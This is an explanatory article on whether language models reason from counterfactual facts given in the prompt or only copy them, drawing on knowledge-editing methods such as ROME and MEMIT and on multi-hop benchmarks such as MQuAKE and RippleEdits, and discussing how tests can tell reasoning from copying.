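# Do language models reason from counterfactual facts given in the prompt, or only repeat them?

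## What is the difference between repeating a counterfactual fact and using it?

A language model learns facts during training, which adjusts its weights, the billions of numbers inside it, to predict the next word in a very large body of text. Given the opening "The Eiffel Tower stands in the city of", most models continue with "Paris". The prompt, which is the text a user supplies, can contradict these facts. Suppose a user writes that the Eiffel Tower stands in Rome and then asks where the tower is. If the model answers "Rome", it may have only repeated a word from the prompt. Or it may have used the new location in a way that changes its other answers too, so that it would answer "Italy" if asked which country the tower is in.

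Research on knowledge editing and on multi-hop question answering is relevant to which account is right. Knowledge editing is meant to change what a model outputs about a fact, either by altering the model's weights or by supplying the new fact when the model is used. Multi-hop question answering involves questions that take more than one fact to answer.

### One question, three premises

Both literatures write a fact as a triple of subject, relation and object, such as (Eiffel Tower, city, Paris) or (Paris, country, France). These two are stored facts, which the model learned in training and can recall without help from the prompt. Many papers call such facts "parametric knowledge" because a model's weights are also called parameters. The question "In which country is the city where the Eiffel Tower stands?" takes two hops, or steps from one entity to another through a relation. Paris is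 the bridge entity, which links the two hops but is not named in the question. Yang, Gribovskaya and colleagues (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Latently Perform Multi-Hop Reasoning?*, write such questions as nested functions, $r_2(r_1(e_1))$. Here the function is country(city(Eiffel Tower)), and the stored facts give France.

Now put a premise in front of the question, that is, a counterfactual fact that contradicts what the model learned.

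"The Eiffel Tower is in Rome" changes the first link, so it is a first-hop premise. The correct answer is Italy, which does not appear in the prompt. The model can reach that answer only by using the stored fact (Rome, country, Italy), which was not needed to answer the original question.

"Paris is in Italy" changes the last link, so it is a second-hop premise. The correct answer is again Italy, but this time the prompt contains it. Yamin, Ghosal and Wilder (2025) use this case in *Can LLMs Reconcile Knowledge Conflicts in Counterfactual Reasoning?* and consider it the harder of the two, because nothing in the wording connects Paris with the tower and the model must make the first hop to connect them. Unlike in the first case, a model can be right without reasoning, by repeating "Italy" from the prompt.

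"New York is in Canada" has no bearing on the tower, and the answer should stay France.

Propagation means giving the answer that follows from the premise and the other relevant facts together. Copying means giving the entity named in the premise, regardless of what the question asks. A stale answer is one that would be correct if the premise were not in the prompt.

| Premise | Propagation | Copying | Stale answer |
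|---|---|---|---|
| The Eiffel Tower is in Rome | Italy | Rome | France |
| Paris is in Italy | Italy | Italy | France |
| New York is in Canada | France | Canada | France |

Only the premise about Rome gives a different answer in every column.

All this assumes a rule about what else changes along with the premise. Yamin and colleagues treat stored facts as a knowledge graph, in which the premise replaces one link and leaves every other link unchanged. This avoids the objection that if Paris belonged to Italy, history would have run differently and nobody would have built the tower. *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (Cohen, Biran and colleagues, 2023) formalizes the same idea. A change $(e, r, o) \rightarrow (e, r, o^*)$ has a "ripple effect", the set of further triples that must change with it. If the new object $o^*$ has its own fact $(o^*, r', z^*)$,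 the answer to the two-step question about $e$ must become $z^*$. This is the first-hop premise, with the Eiffel Tower as $e$, Rome as $o^*$ and Italy as $z^*$. If another entity $e'$ leads to $e$, the answer to the two-step question about $e'$ must become $o^*$. This is the second-hop premise, with the tower as $e'$, Paris as $e$ and Italy as $o^*$.

The rule settles some questions better than others. Yamin and colleagues also ask which language people would speak in Paris if Paris were in Spain. The answer is Spanish if a city takes its language from its country, but a model may equally have stored (Paris, language, French) as a separate fact, which the premise does not change. The tower question avoids this ambiguity because anything located in a city is also in that city's country.

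### Setting one fact aside and keeping the rest

If the prompt supplies every fact that a question needs, the model can answer from the prompt alone. Yang and colleagues give the example of a prompt with two facts, that the singer of "Superstition" is Stevie Wonder and that Stevie Wonder's mother is Lula, followed by the question of who the singer's mother is. If the prompt supplies none of the facts, they all have to come from the model's weights. A counterfactual premise creates a mixed case, in which one fact comes from the prompt and the other from the weights.

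Yamin and colleagues tested this mixed case on commercial models and on small transformers of their own, and they name two abilities it requires. Contextual override is setting aside a stored fact that the prompt contradicts. Selective retrieval is still recalling the other stored facts. Under "Paris is in Italy", the model has to drop (Paris, country, France) and keep (Eiffel Tower, city, Paris). Under "The Eiffel Tower is in Rome", it has to drop the tower's stored city and recall Rome's country from memory. Under the New York premise, a false statement of the same form, it has to keep both stored links.

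A model gives stale answers when the prompt overrides too little of its stored knowledge, and tends to copy from the prompt when it overrides too much. Answers can also be wrong in other ways. Cohen and colleagues sorted failures by hand into answers that had not changed, abstentions such as "unknown", and wrong entities or unrelated text.

### How a transformer arrives at an answer

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer splits the prompt into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. It then runs these vectors through a stack of layers, of which GPT-3 has 96. The vector for one token at one layer is called a hidden state.

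Each layer has two parts, which Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe as reading from the hidden states and adding their results back in. In the notation of Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, the hidden state of token $i$ after layer $l$ is

$$h_i^{(l)} = h_i^{(l-1)} + a_i^{(l)} + m_i^{(l)}$$

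where $a$ is the contribution of attention and $m$ that of the MLP (multilayer perceptron), a small network that works on each token separately. After the last layer, the model converts the hidden state of the final token into a probability for every possible next token.

Attention is the only part of the model that moves information between positions. It consists of many heads running in parallel, each of which adds information from one token's hidden state to another's. The computation at each token can use only that token and earlier ones, so the order of the premise and the question matters. If the premise comes first, every word of the question can draw on it. If the premise comes after the question, the hidden states for the question's words are the same as they would be without it, and only the tokens after the premise can combine the two.

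Meng and colleagues used a method they call causal tracing to show that MLP sublayers matter for recalling stored facts in GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion weights. They ran the model on a factual sentence, then ran it again with random noise added to the subject's tokens, which lowered the probability of the correct word by an average of 18.6 percentage points over 1,000 facts. In a third run, they kept the noise but restored a single hidden state to its clean value. Restoring the layer 15 state at the subject's last token recovered 8.7 points. Restoring only one type of contribution at that token recovered up to 6.6 points for the MLP and 1.6 for attention. They interpret these results to mean that MLPs in the middle layers look up properties of the subject, and attention in higher layers carries the result to the end of the prompt, where the model predicts the next word.

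This outline shows why copying is easier. To answer "Rome" when asked where the tower stands, the model needs a head at the last position to copy "Rome" from the premise to the output. Elhage and colleagues found heads that can do this even in two-layer models without MLPs. These induction heads find an earlier occurrence of the current token and raise the probability of the token that followed it.

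*From Architecture to Output* (2026) tested how readily models repeat false statements planted in 31-line texts. On facts they had got right without the text, models with attention still repeated the falsehood in 93.5 to 100 percent of cases. State-space models, which carry forward a running summary of the text and do not go back to individual tokens, repeated falsehoods less often. Across all conflicting items, five state-space models averaged 53 percent and nine attention models averaged 91 percent. Fourteen models is a small sample, but the gap fits the view that models copy through attention.

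Answering the country question takes more than repetition. Information about Rome has to reach a point in the network where later MLP sublayers can still turn it into Italy. Since the layers run once and in order, few are left for the second hop if the bridge entity, Rome, emerges late. *Hopping Too Late* (Biran, Gottesman and colleagues, 2024) studied this difficulty on pairs of stored facts.

### Answering at once and writing out the steps

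A model writes one token at a time, and each token becomes part of the input for the next, so it can answer the tower question in two ways. In a direct answer, the first word after the prompt is the country. If the model combines facts to get there, it has to do so inside its layers, which researchers call latent reasoning. In a chain of thought, the model first writes the intermediate steps, that the tower is in Rome and that Rome is in Italy. Once "Rome" is in the text, the second hop is a one-hop question that the model can work on from the first layer.

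Experimenters word the prompt to get either a direct answer or step-by-step reasoning. In their tests on cause and effect, Yamin and colleagues use one prompt that asks for only a yes or no and another that asks the model to think step by step before answering. Only the direct prompt invites the model to extrapolate beyond the given context, so the prompts differ in more than whether they ask for written steps. Reasoning models such as GPT-5 (Thinking) work through intermediate steps without being asked, so even a one-word reply from one of them does not count as a direct answer here.

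### A fact in the prompt and a fact in the weights

The Eiffel Tower moved to Rome in the research literature some time ago, though by another route. Meng and colleagues used it as a showcase for Rank-One Model Editing (ROME), a method that writes a new fact into a model's weights. ROME treats the output matrix $W$ of one MLP sublayer as a lookup table in which a key vector for the subject retrieves a value vector with the subject's properties. To relocate the tower, the method computes a key $k_*$ for "Eiffel Tower" and a value $v_*$ that makes the model output "Rome", and then solves for the new matrix that satisfies $\hat{W}k_* = v_*$ while disturbing the other stored pairs as little as possible:

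$$\hat{W} = W + \Lambda (C^{-1}k_*)^T$$

Here $C$ summarises the keys already in use, and $\Lambda$ scales the correction to the gap between the old value and the new one. When the edited model is given text about travelling to the tower from Berlin, it treats the tower as being in Rome, even though the prompt contains no such premise.

Meng and colleagues described the difference between using a fact and repeating it as the difference between knowing and saying, and they proposed two signs of knowing. The new fact should hold across different wordings and contexts (generalization), and unrelated facts should stay the same (specificity). For example, an edit that places one tourist attraction in Rome should not move others there. Cohen and colleagues also required facts that follow from the edit to change. They judged weight edits by ROME and two related methods to be mostly surface-level.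 In-context editing, which leaves the weights unchanged and states the new fact in the prompt after "Imagine that", performed best overall, though its results were far from complete.

A ROME edit changes what the MLP retrieves when the model processes the subject's name, whereas a premise in the prompt leaves the old association in the weights intact and adds words from which attention can fetch the new one. *What Survives When Activation Steering Is Used as Memory* (2026) includes a small check of the second method, in which the prompt stated a dog's name and then asked for it. Stopping the answer from attending to the word "dog" did not reduce the benefit of having the fact in the prompt, but stopping it from attending to the name removed 59 percent of that benefit. The check covered seven items and two small models, so it illustrates the mechanism more than it establishes it.

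Models can be much better at repeating facts stored in their weights than at using them. Shi (2026), in *Write Facts the Way Models Read Them*, fine-tuned three models of seven to eight billion weights, training them further on sentences that stated new facts. The models then recalled the new facts 97 to 100 percent of the time. They answered 81 to 89 percent of two-hop questions correctly when the new entity was the final answer, but only about 30 percent when it was the intermediate step. Before fine-tuning, the same models had answered just over half of these latter chains correctly from their own stored facts. In roughly a quarter to half of the errors, the models gave the new entity itself, like answering "Rome" when the question asks for a country.

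These percentages come from fine-tuning and do not carry over to premises in a prompt, though the gap may run in the same direction. *Benchmarking Safety Risks of Knowledge-Intensive Reasoning under Malicious Knowledge Editing* (2026) compared weight edits with in-context edits on older models, from GPT-2 XL to GPT-4. Both methods had high success on the edited fact but much lower accuracy on multi-hop questions.

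### What a correct repetition is evidence of

People often use documents, search results and saved notes to give language models facts that are newer than the training data or that hold only for the case at hand. The natural check, asking the model to repeat the fact, shows little more than whether it can retrieve the words. An assistant told that a company has moved its office from Paris to Rome could pass this check by giving the new address and still draft a contract under French law.

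*MemFail* (2026), a stress test of memory systems for language models, counts such cases, in which the system retrieves the right note but the model does not apply it, as reasoning failures. In one case, a man named Marek gives a carved coin only to friends of at least seven years' standing. The model quoted the note about a friend who had passed the seven-year mark, then answered that Marek would "probably" give the coin. The benchmark's expected answer was a plain yes. But "only" makes seven years of friendship necessary, not sufficient, and Marek is "usually" ready after seven years according to the retrieved note, so the model's caution looks defensible. The same caution would not be justified in the question about the tower, because Rome is certainly in Italy.

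## How can a test tell reasoning from copying?

A test of reasoning needs questions where copying and reasoning lead to different answers. We can imagine three models that each follow one fixed strategy on the question "In which country is the city where the Eiffel Tower stands?"

| Strategy | First-hop premise: The Eiffel Tower is in Rome | Second-hop premise: Paris is in Italy | Irrelevant premise: New York is in Canada |
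|---|---|---|---|
| Copy the premise | Rome (wrong) | Italy (right) | Canada (wrong) |
| Ignore the premise | France (wrong) | France (wrong) | France (right) |
| Reason from the premise | Italy (right) | Italy (right) | France (right) |

The copying model would score 100 percent on a test made up only of second-hop premises. When Yamin and colleagues fine-tuned small transformers on equal shares of all three kinds of premise, the models just repeated the premise's entity early in training, which gave them high accuracy on the second-hop items.

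A test with a first-hop premise can detect a model that copies the premise. It can also detect a model that ignores the premise, as long as the new city is in another country. "The Eiffel Tower is in Lyon" changes the first hop, but the correct country is still France, so a model could answer correctly without using the premise.

A model might answer "Italy" correctly without connecting Rome with the tower, because the words "Rome" and "country" in the prompt could be enough to suggest it. Irrelevant premises test for this, and they work best when they have the same form as the relevant ones. Given "Big Ben is in Rome" and asked which country the Eiffel Tower is in, a model that merely associates Rome with Italy will answer "Italy" instead of "France". *Propagating Knowledge Updates to LMs Through Distillation* (2023) describes a one-hop version of this check, in which the model should still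 continue "The Eiffel Tower is in Rome. The Louvre is in" with "Paris".

A test still needs second-hop premises, because a model could simply use the premises that share a name with the question and ignore the rest. Such a model would correctly apply the premise about the Eiffel Tower and ignore those about Big Ben and New York. It would fail only on "Paris is in Italy", because the question does not mention Paris.

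A sound test therefore needs all three kinds of premise and a separate score for each. In an equal mix, a model that copies any premise about Paris or its landmarks and ignores the rest would get two thirds of the answers right. For one of their experiments, Yamin and colleagues plot the accuracy on the kind of premise with the worst results, so good results on the other kinds cannot raise it.

Another way to rule out copying is to keep the correct answer out of the prompt. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Context Reliance in Unstructured Knowledge Editing*, fine-tuned models on whole texts and found that the models were poor at recalling facts from late in a text. When the researchers put the preceding part of the text back into the prompt, the probability of the right answer almost recovered. The models could not have copied the answers, because the researchers had made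 sure that the restored text did not contain them. In a two-hop question, a premise for the first hop leaves the final answer out, whereas a premise for the second hop has to state it. In one example from *On the Limitations of Rank-One Model Editing in Answering Multi-hop Questions* (2026), an edit moves the Burj Khalifa to Spain, and the model is then asked which country the world's tallest building is in. The correct answer, "Spain", is also the word that the edit taught the model to produce.

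### Answers that skip the bridge entity

A model can also avoid reasoning by drawing on its training instead of the prompt. If "Eiffel Tower" and "France" often occur together in the training text, the model may link them directly and never use Paris. Ordinary questions don't reveal this shortcut, because it gives the same answer as the two hops. With a premise about Rome or Paris, the shortcut still gives "France", which is now a stale answer. Under the New York premise, "France" is correct, so giving that answer isn't evidence that the model made both hops.

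Biran and colleagues look for shortcuts by deleting part of the question. For example, one question asks the model to complete "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is", where the bridge entity is John Lennon and the answer is Yoko Ono. Deleting the first entity leaves "The spouse of the performer is". A model that still produces Yoko Ono is probably guessing a famous name. Deleting the first relation instead leaves "The spouse of Imagine is". A model that produces Yoko Ono here has probably linked her directly to the song. For each model, they discard every question it still answers correctly after either deletion. Depending on the model, this left between 70,334 and 74,056 of the 82,020 questions, a reduction of roughly 10 to 14 percent. For the wrong answers they analyzed, they also checked that the model knew both single facts, which rules out a missing fact as the cause.

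This filter finds a shortcut only if the shortcut still works after part of the question is deleted, and a model might need the full wording to recall a memorized answer. Yang, Kassner and colleagues (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, therefore checked the training text itself. Their example is the question of which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born. The bridge entity is 1984 and the answer is the United States. A model could answer correctly without using the year because the actress and the country often appear together (a subject-object shortcut), or because "United States" is a common continuation of "the country of" (a relation-object shortcut). They write that earlier studies, including the first study by Yang and colleagues, with its question about the singer of "Superstition",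 did not deal with this adequately. They also fault Biran and colleagues for overlooking subject-object shortcuts. This seems a little harsh, since deleting the relation is an indirect check for such links.

The new dataset, SOCRATES, began with about 100,000 questions built from Wikidata, a public database of facts. Yang and colleagues removed every question whose first entity and answer appear together in any of about 4.8 billion documents, which left 7,232 questions. The documents come from six public collections and stand in for the training data that most developers do not publish. At test time, they also applied a deletion filter like that of Biran and colleagues and excluded cases in which a model listed several candidates or wrote down the bridge entity. Their main measure, latent composability, is the share of two-hop questions that a model answers correctly among those for which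 it knows both single facts.

They also built a comparison set with nearly the same mix of question types but none of these safeguards. Averaged over models, latent composability was about three times lower with the safeguards than without them. Because the questions and scoring rules both differed between the two conditions, the comparison does not show how much each safeguard contributed. In an older dataset, Compositional Celebrities, they found that for 85 percent of the questions, the first entity and the answer occur together at least once in Dolma, a large public training corpus. Seeing the two names together gives a model an opportunity to learn the link directly, but the model may still have needed both hops to answer.

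Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o, the best of the 41 models tested on SOCRATES in 2024, scored only 8.4 and 7.6 percent overall. Removing co-occurring pairs left a test in which the bridge entity is a year in about 96 percent of questions, so the overall scores mostly reflect performance on those questions. The two models scored 6.7 and 5.7 percent when the bridge entity was a year, but 82.6 and 84.5 percent when it was a country. The country scores come from at most 166 questions. SOCRATES has only 33 questions with a city as the bridge entity, as in the tower question.

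Shortcuts matter more once a fact changes. In *Investigating Multi-Hop Factual Shortcuts in Knowledge Editing of Large Language Models*, Ju, Chen and colleagues (2024) give the example of a model that has linked "the next Olympic Games" directly to Asia. If an edit moves the Games from Japan to France, the model may state the new host country correctly and still name Asia as the continent. They examined 3,000 questions of two to four hops from MQuAKE, a benchmark for knowledge editing, and found that in more than two thirds, the first entity and the original answer occur together somewhere in Wikipedia. One question asks for the nationality of Twitter's chief executive, and "Twitter" and "United States of America" occur together more than 35,000 times.

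Ju and colleagues then used three methods to edit the weights of two models, GPT-J and LLaMA-2 7B, and asked each question in three phrasings. They counted a failure as a shortcut if the edited model answered all the single-hop questions correctly but gave the old answer to the multi-hop question. This happened for at least one phrasing in 15 to 24 percent of cases, depending on the model and method.

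However, a model could also reach "Asia" by two proper hops through Japan, if it still recalls the old host country when asked the longer question despite the edit, so the old answer does not prove a direct link. Ju and colleagues have two further pieces of evidence for direct links. Questions that drew the old answer in all three phrasings tended to have first entities and answers that co-occur more often. And when they set to zero the neurons that contributed most to the multi-hop answers, old answers became less frequent, for example falling from 32.1 to 25.4 percent in LLaMA-2 edited with ROME. Yet correct answers rose only from 17.7 to 19.2 percent in that case, and with another editing method they fell slightly. So direct links probably explain some of the old answers, but removing them seldom makes the model reason correctly.

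Tests with a premise in the prompt need a modified filter. Deleting the tower from the question leaves "The Eiffel Tower is in Rome. In which country is the city?" Italy is a sensible answer to that, so the filter would discard a good item. Swapping the entity works better than deleting it. After the same premise, the experimenter can ask for the country of the city where Big Ben stands. A model that answers "United Kingdom" to this and "Italy" to the original question has applied the premise only to the tower.

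### What counts as a correct answer

The same output can pass under one scoring rule and fail under another. Yang and colleagues use the simplest rule, exact match, which requires the model's output to match an accepted name of the correct entity, apart from trivial differences in spelling and punctuation. If the correct answer is Italy, a model that writes "Rome" or "unknown" fails.

*MQuAKE* (2023) is more lenient. It has three phrasings of each multi-hop question and counts the item as correct if the model answers any one of them correctly. Ju and colleagues show how much this matters by reporting how many phrasings each model got right. After edits with ROME, LLaMA-2 answered at least one phrasing correctly for 12.2 percent of the items, but all three for only 3.8 percent. The average over single phrasings works out at 7.6 percent. A user could hardly rely on a model that propagates a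 premise in one phrasing and drops it in the next two, although there is a case for some leniency because a clumsily worded question can lead a model that has the fact to answer incorrectly.

*PokeMQA* (2023) uses a stricter rule, hop-wise answering accuracy, which counts the final answer only if every intermediate answer the model states is also the expected one. This catches a model that correctly answers Italy but gives Milan as an intermediate answer when something else was expected. The rule works only if the model writes out its steps, so it can't be used on direct answers.

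The weakest rule compares two probabilities. Meng and colleagues introduced it with CounterFact, a set of 21,919 counterfactual edits, as the Efficacy Score. An edit from the old object $o^c$ to the new object $o^*$ succeeds if

$$P(o^*) > P(o^c)$$

after the edit. The model does not have to produce the new object. It only has to find it more probable than the old one. The following probabilities are invented to show what can go wrong. The column for the country question applies the rule to a two-hop question, although CounterFact uses it for the edited fact and for paraphrases of it.

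| Invented probability of the next word | "The Eiffel Tower is in" | "The country where the Eiffel Tower stands is" |
|---|---|---|
| New answer | Rome: 0.08 | Italy: 0.06 |
| Old answer | Paris: 0.05 | France: 0.05 |
| Most probable word | Europe: 0.40 | Rome: 0.55 |

This model passes both times, since 0.08 and 0.06 are each more than 0.05. But if it always gave its most probable word, it would answer the first prompt with neither Rome nor Paris, and the second with neither Italy nor France. On the country question it is copying "Rome" from the prompt, which the rule can't detect because it compares only "Italy" and "France". Meng and colleagues also report the mean difference between the two probabilities. Here the differences would be only 0.03 and 0.01, which would at least raise suspicion.

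The comparison is useful for showing whether an edit has shifted a model's preference, even when the model would phrase its answer in an unexpected way. It is still common. *Spectral Characterization and Mitigation of Sequential Knowledge Editing Collapse* (2026) applies it to edited facts and to paraphrases, and *On the Limitations of Rank-One Model Editing in Answering Multi-hop Questions* uses it for edited facts alongside a separate accuracy score for multi-hop questions. A high efficacy score in such papers does not mean that the model would state the new fact, let alone reason from it.

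### Does the tower stay in Paris?

All these rules depend on the test's author knowing the right answer. If the prompt says "Paris is in Italy" and asks which country the Eiffel Tower is in, the expected answer is Italy, assuming the tower is still in Paris. But someone could instead keep the fact that the tower is in France and conclude that it is no longer in Paris. Logic alone doesn't determine which answer is right.

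Liu, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *EVEDIT*, turn this into a formal argument. They call the facts that stay true throughout an edit the deduction anchor, and everything that follows from the anchor together with the edit the editing boundary. Let $K$ be the facts a model held before, $E$ the edit, $A$ the anchor, and $B(X)$ everything that follows from $X$. The model should give up the set $D$ and end with $K'$:

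$$D = \{p \in K : \neg p \in B(A \cup E)\}, \qquad K' = B((K \setminus D) \cup E)$$

There is one condition. Nothing that follows from the facts the model keeps may contradict the editing boundary.

For example, suppose the old facts are that the tower is in Paris, Paris is in France, and the tower is in France. The edit is that Paris is in Italy. We assume that a place is in only one country and that anything in a city is also in that city's country.

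- With an empty anchor, the model gives up only the fact that Paris is in France. It keeps the tower both in Paris and in France, from which it follows that Paris is in France after all. That contradicts the edit.
- If the anchor contains every old fact that the edit does not directly contradict, the tower is again in Paris and in France, and the contradiction returns.
- If the anchor is "the tower is in Paris", the tower is now in Italy.
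- If the anchor is "the tower is in France", the tower is no longer in Paris and the answer to the question remains France.

Liu and colleagues prove that the empty anchor and the maximal anchor fail in this way for any edit that contradicts some old facts and bears on others. They criticize Cohen and colleagues for implicitly assuming the maximal anchor. A defender of the knowledge-graph rule can reply that the tower's city and the city's country are links in the graph, whereas the tower's country is inferred from them and must be inferred again after every change. This gives a unique answer, Italy, but it assumes that the model's knowledge has the same structure, which is not true of a model that links the tower directly to France. If a model answers "France", a follow-up question can help show why. The model has used another anchor if it also denies that the tower is in Paris, but it has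 failed to apply the premise if it still places the tower there.

Philosophers were asking what else would change if a fact were different long before language models existed. *Fundamental Problems With Model Editing* (Hase, Hofweber and colleagues, 2024) lists twelve open problems, several of which concern what an edit ought to change. If a model learns that Barack Obama and Justin Trudeau are compatriots, they could both be American, both Canadian, or both something else. The philosopher David Lewis proposed judging such cases by which possible world is most similar to the actual one, but similarity is often hard to assess. It does help with "The Eiffel Tower is in Rome", which could mean that Rome is now in France, because moving one tower is plainly a smaller change than moving a capital. "Paris is in Italy" is less clear-cut. Hase and colleagues point out that even a simple denial, such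 as saying that the British prime minister no longer lives at 10 Downing Street, leaves many possibilities open.

A bare statement such as "The Space Needle is in London", an example that Hase and colleagues take from the format of editing datasets, also gives no source or evidence. They note that a model may sometimes do better to doubt a user's false claim than to accept it. So if a false premise is asserted and the model still answers from the original fact, it could be refusing to believe the premise. Wording the premise as a supposition ("If Paris were in Italy") avoids this problem, because the model can reason from a supposition without believing it.

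Liu and colleagues propose to supply the missing context by describing an event that causes the change. They had GPT-3.5 remove CounterFact edits that could not happen as future events, then write such descriptions for the rest. LLaMA-2 and Mistral models were generally more certain of their answers when the prompt contained the description rather than only the bare fact. But a model can be more certain without being more accurate, and a longer description gives it more words to copy. Liu and colleagues also concede that a description with too little detail leaves some questions open.

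A more direct remedy is to state in the prompt what stays fixed. This removes much of the ambiguity about the tower, but the wording should not supply the fact the model is supposed to recall. With "Suppose Paris were in Italy and the Eiffel Tower were still in Paris", the model can answer from the prompt alone. "Suppose Paris were in Italy and every building stayed in its present city" makes the answer just as clear, but the model still has to remember which city the tower is in.

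Adding such a clause doesn't fix the question about Obama and Trudeau, because only stating their common nationality would settle it. For questions like this, a test can compare probabilities instead of answers if its designers control the whole world the question is about. Hase and colleagues built such a world from Wikidata entities and dependencies they defined themselves, for example that a person who studied at a school of architecture is more likely to be an architect. They trained a language model from scratch on sentences about this world and fitted a Bayesian model to the same sentences, so that they could calculate how probable each related fact should be after an edit. The edited language model's probabilities consistently diverged from the calculated ones. Nobody can calculate these probabilities for premises about the real world, so a benchmark built on such premises is better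 off leaving out questions whose answer depends on which of several equally plausible worlds the reader has in mind.

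## What did multi-hop knowledge-editing benchmarks find?

In 2023, two research groups published benchmarks that test whether changing a fact in a model also changes its answers to questions that depend on that fact. Both found that after models' weights were edited, the models could usually state the new fact but often failed to use it to answer other questions. One group also tried stating the new fact in the prompt, which worked better overall, but not in every case.

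### From WALL-E to Beijing

Zhong, Wu and colleagues built *MQuAKE* from chains of two to four facts in Wikidata. They kept a chain only if GPT-J, an open model with six billion weights, could recall every fact in it. ChatGPT then wrote three phrasings of a question that names the first entity in the chain and asks for the last. To edit a chain, the researchers randomly picked one to four of its facts and gave each a new object that fits the same relation. The full set has 9,218 questions, and they used 3,000 of them in their experiments.

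In one benchmark example, two edits make James Watt, the Scottish engineer, the creator of the film *WALL-E* and put the University of Glasgow's headquarters in Beijing. The model must then name the city where the employer of *WALL-E*'s creator has its headquarters.

| Hop | Before the edits | After the edits |
|---|---|---|
| WALL-E's creator | Andrew Stanton | James Watt (edited) |
| The creator's employer | Pixar | University of Glasgow |
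| The employer's headquarters | Emeryville | Beijing (edited) |

Watt's employer, like Rome's country in the tower example, is a stored fact that matters only because of the first edit. A model that ignores both edits would answer Emeryville, and one that applies only the first would answer Glasgow.

Zhong and colleagues made the edits in the models' weights. In GPT-J, MEMIT, a successor to ROME that spreads each change over several layers, stored the facts best. The edited model recalled 96.2 percent of the new facts. For 91.3 percent of the questions, it could answer every hop of the new chain when asked about each one separately. But it answered only 7.0 percent of the multi-hop questions, compared with 40.5 percent before editing. A question counted as correct if the model answered any one of three phrasings correctly. ROME reached 7.4 percent. A second model, Vicuna-7B, fell from 30.2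 to 4.9 percent with MEMIT.

Forgetting single facts explains little of this drop. If GPT-J had combined facts as well after the edits as before, its multi-hop accuracy would have been about 37 percent (0.913 × 40.5).

The fall in accuracy from 40.5 to 7.0 percent probably overstates how much the edits harmed the model's reasoning. When the unedited model wrote out its steps, it correctly answered 39.5 percent of the two-hop questions but 52.4 percent of the four-hop ones. Longer chains should be harder to reason through, so some of their answers were probably easy to guess. One four-hop example starts from Winnie the Pooh and ends at the official language of a country, which is English. An edit changes the correct answer and makes such a guess wrong, so the low score after editing is more informative than the size of the drop.

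The accuracy of GPT-J edited with ROME also fell as the number of hops increased. When it wrote out its steps, the edited model answered 37.3 percent of the two-hop questions, almost as many as before editing, but only 10.0 percent of the three-hop questions and 7.7 percent of the four-hop questions.

GPT-J failed even when the edits were realistic rather than strange. Zhong and colleagues also made a set of 1,868 questions from real changes between 2021 and 2023, such as Rishi Sunak replacing Boris Johnson as British prime minister. GPT-J recalled all of these edits after MEMIT had written them into its weights, but only 0.3 percent of its direct answers to the multi-hop questions were right.

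### The missing prompt condition

The 7 percent is evidence about how models reason from facts written into their weights, and it doesn't show that they can't reason from new facts in general. The paper did not test the simplest alternative, which is to put the edited facts before the question and let the model answer. Its own method, MeLLo, is the only one tested that gives the model edits as text, but it also splits the question into sub-questions and looks up an edit for each.

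Putting the edits in the prompt would not make the benchmark a good test of reasoning from premises either. In 1,188 of the 3,000 questions, every hop has an edit, so the prompt would contain the entire chain and the model would need no stored facts. *On the Limitations of Rank-One Model Editing in Answering Multi-hop Questions* counts 359 two-hop questions with a single edit in the second hop, which a model can answer by copying, and 240 with a single edit in the first.

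### How much do the errors in MQuAKE matter?

A later audit found that up to 33 or 76 percent of the benchmark's questions and answer labels were corrupted, depending on the case. It also found that many editing methods exploited peculiarities of the data, which is a serious problem because researchers often tested new methods on this benchmark alone.

One problem is that questions can conflict when a researcher loads all their edits into the model at once. For example, one question may come with an edit that moves the University of Glasgow to Beijing, while another relies on the university still being in Glasgow. The second question's answer label is then wrong. In September 2024, Zhong and colleagues replaced their 3,000 questions with a set in which each subject and relation has at most one object after all the edits. The figures above come from this corrected version.

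The main finding still holds. The researchers obtained the 7.0 percent by editing the model for one question at a time, so edits for other questions could not interfere. Badly worded questions could still lower the score, but they should also have lowered it before editing. Comparisons between methods are much less reliable when they use an uncorrected version of the benchmark and apply many edits at once, because a method can then lose points for applying the edits faithfully.

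Researchers still use the benchmark, so the choice of version matters. *CaKE* (2025) tests weight editors on two versions of the 3,000-question set and on the questions about real changes. *Robust Knowledge Editing via Explicit Reasoning Chains for Distractor-Resilient Multi-Hop QA* (2025) adds up to two irrelevant facts for every fact that a question needs. These additions address a weakness of the original benchmark, which barely penalizes a method that applies every edit it finds.

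### RippleEdits and the "Imagine that" prompt

The other benchmark from 2023, RippleEdits, does include a condition in which the new fact is given in the prompt. Cohen and colleagues collected 2,000 recent facts, 1,000 facts about randomly chosen entities and 1,000 about popular ones. The recent facts are true, and the editing method must add them to a model trained before they appeared in Wikidata. In the other two groups, they replaced each fact's true object with a false one, so these edits are counterfactual.

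Each edit has six tests, two of which use it as a premise in a two-hop question, either in the first hop (Compositionality I) or the second (Compositionality II). For example, one edit gives the musician Prince a new sibling, Nicholas Carminowe. In Compositionality I, the model must give the profession of Prince's sibling. In Compositionality II, it must name the siblings of the founder of Paisley Park Records, who is Prince. The remaining tests cover logical consequences, other names for the same subject, and facts that should not change.

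For in-context editing, the researchers put one sentence before the test question. In their template, the premise about the tower would read "Imagine that Rome would have been the city of the Eiffel Tower". They gave no worked examples and did not ask the model to write out its reasoning steps.

The benchmark counted an edit only if the model gave the new object when asked for it directly, and counted a test question only if the model had answered it correctly before the edit. These filters help separate repeating a fact from using it, because they restrict the test to cases where the model can repeat the new fact and knows the facts around it. They also make the scores higher than a user would see. For GPT-3, the filters left 665 of the 1,000 edits to popular entities and 822 of the 2,000 recent facts, along with 94 and 55 percent of the test questions, respectively.

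GPT-3, in a version with 175 billion weights, got these scores with the fact in the prompt:

| Kind of edit | First-hop premise (Compositionality I) | Second-hop premise (Compositionality II) |
|---|---|---|
| Recent, true facts | 100 | 91.3 |
| Counterfactual, random entities | 83.3 | 89.7 |
| Counterfactual, popular entities | 86.1 | 65.6 |

GPT-3's perfect score was on true facts it was unlikely to have learned, so it often had no conflicting fact to override. The counterfactual edits are closer to premises about the Eiffel Tower. GPT-3 still answered more than 80% of the first-hop questions about these edits correctly, which copying cannot explain.

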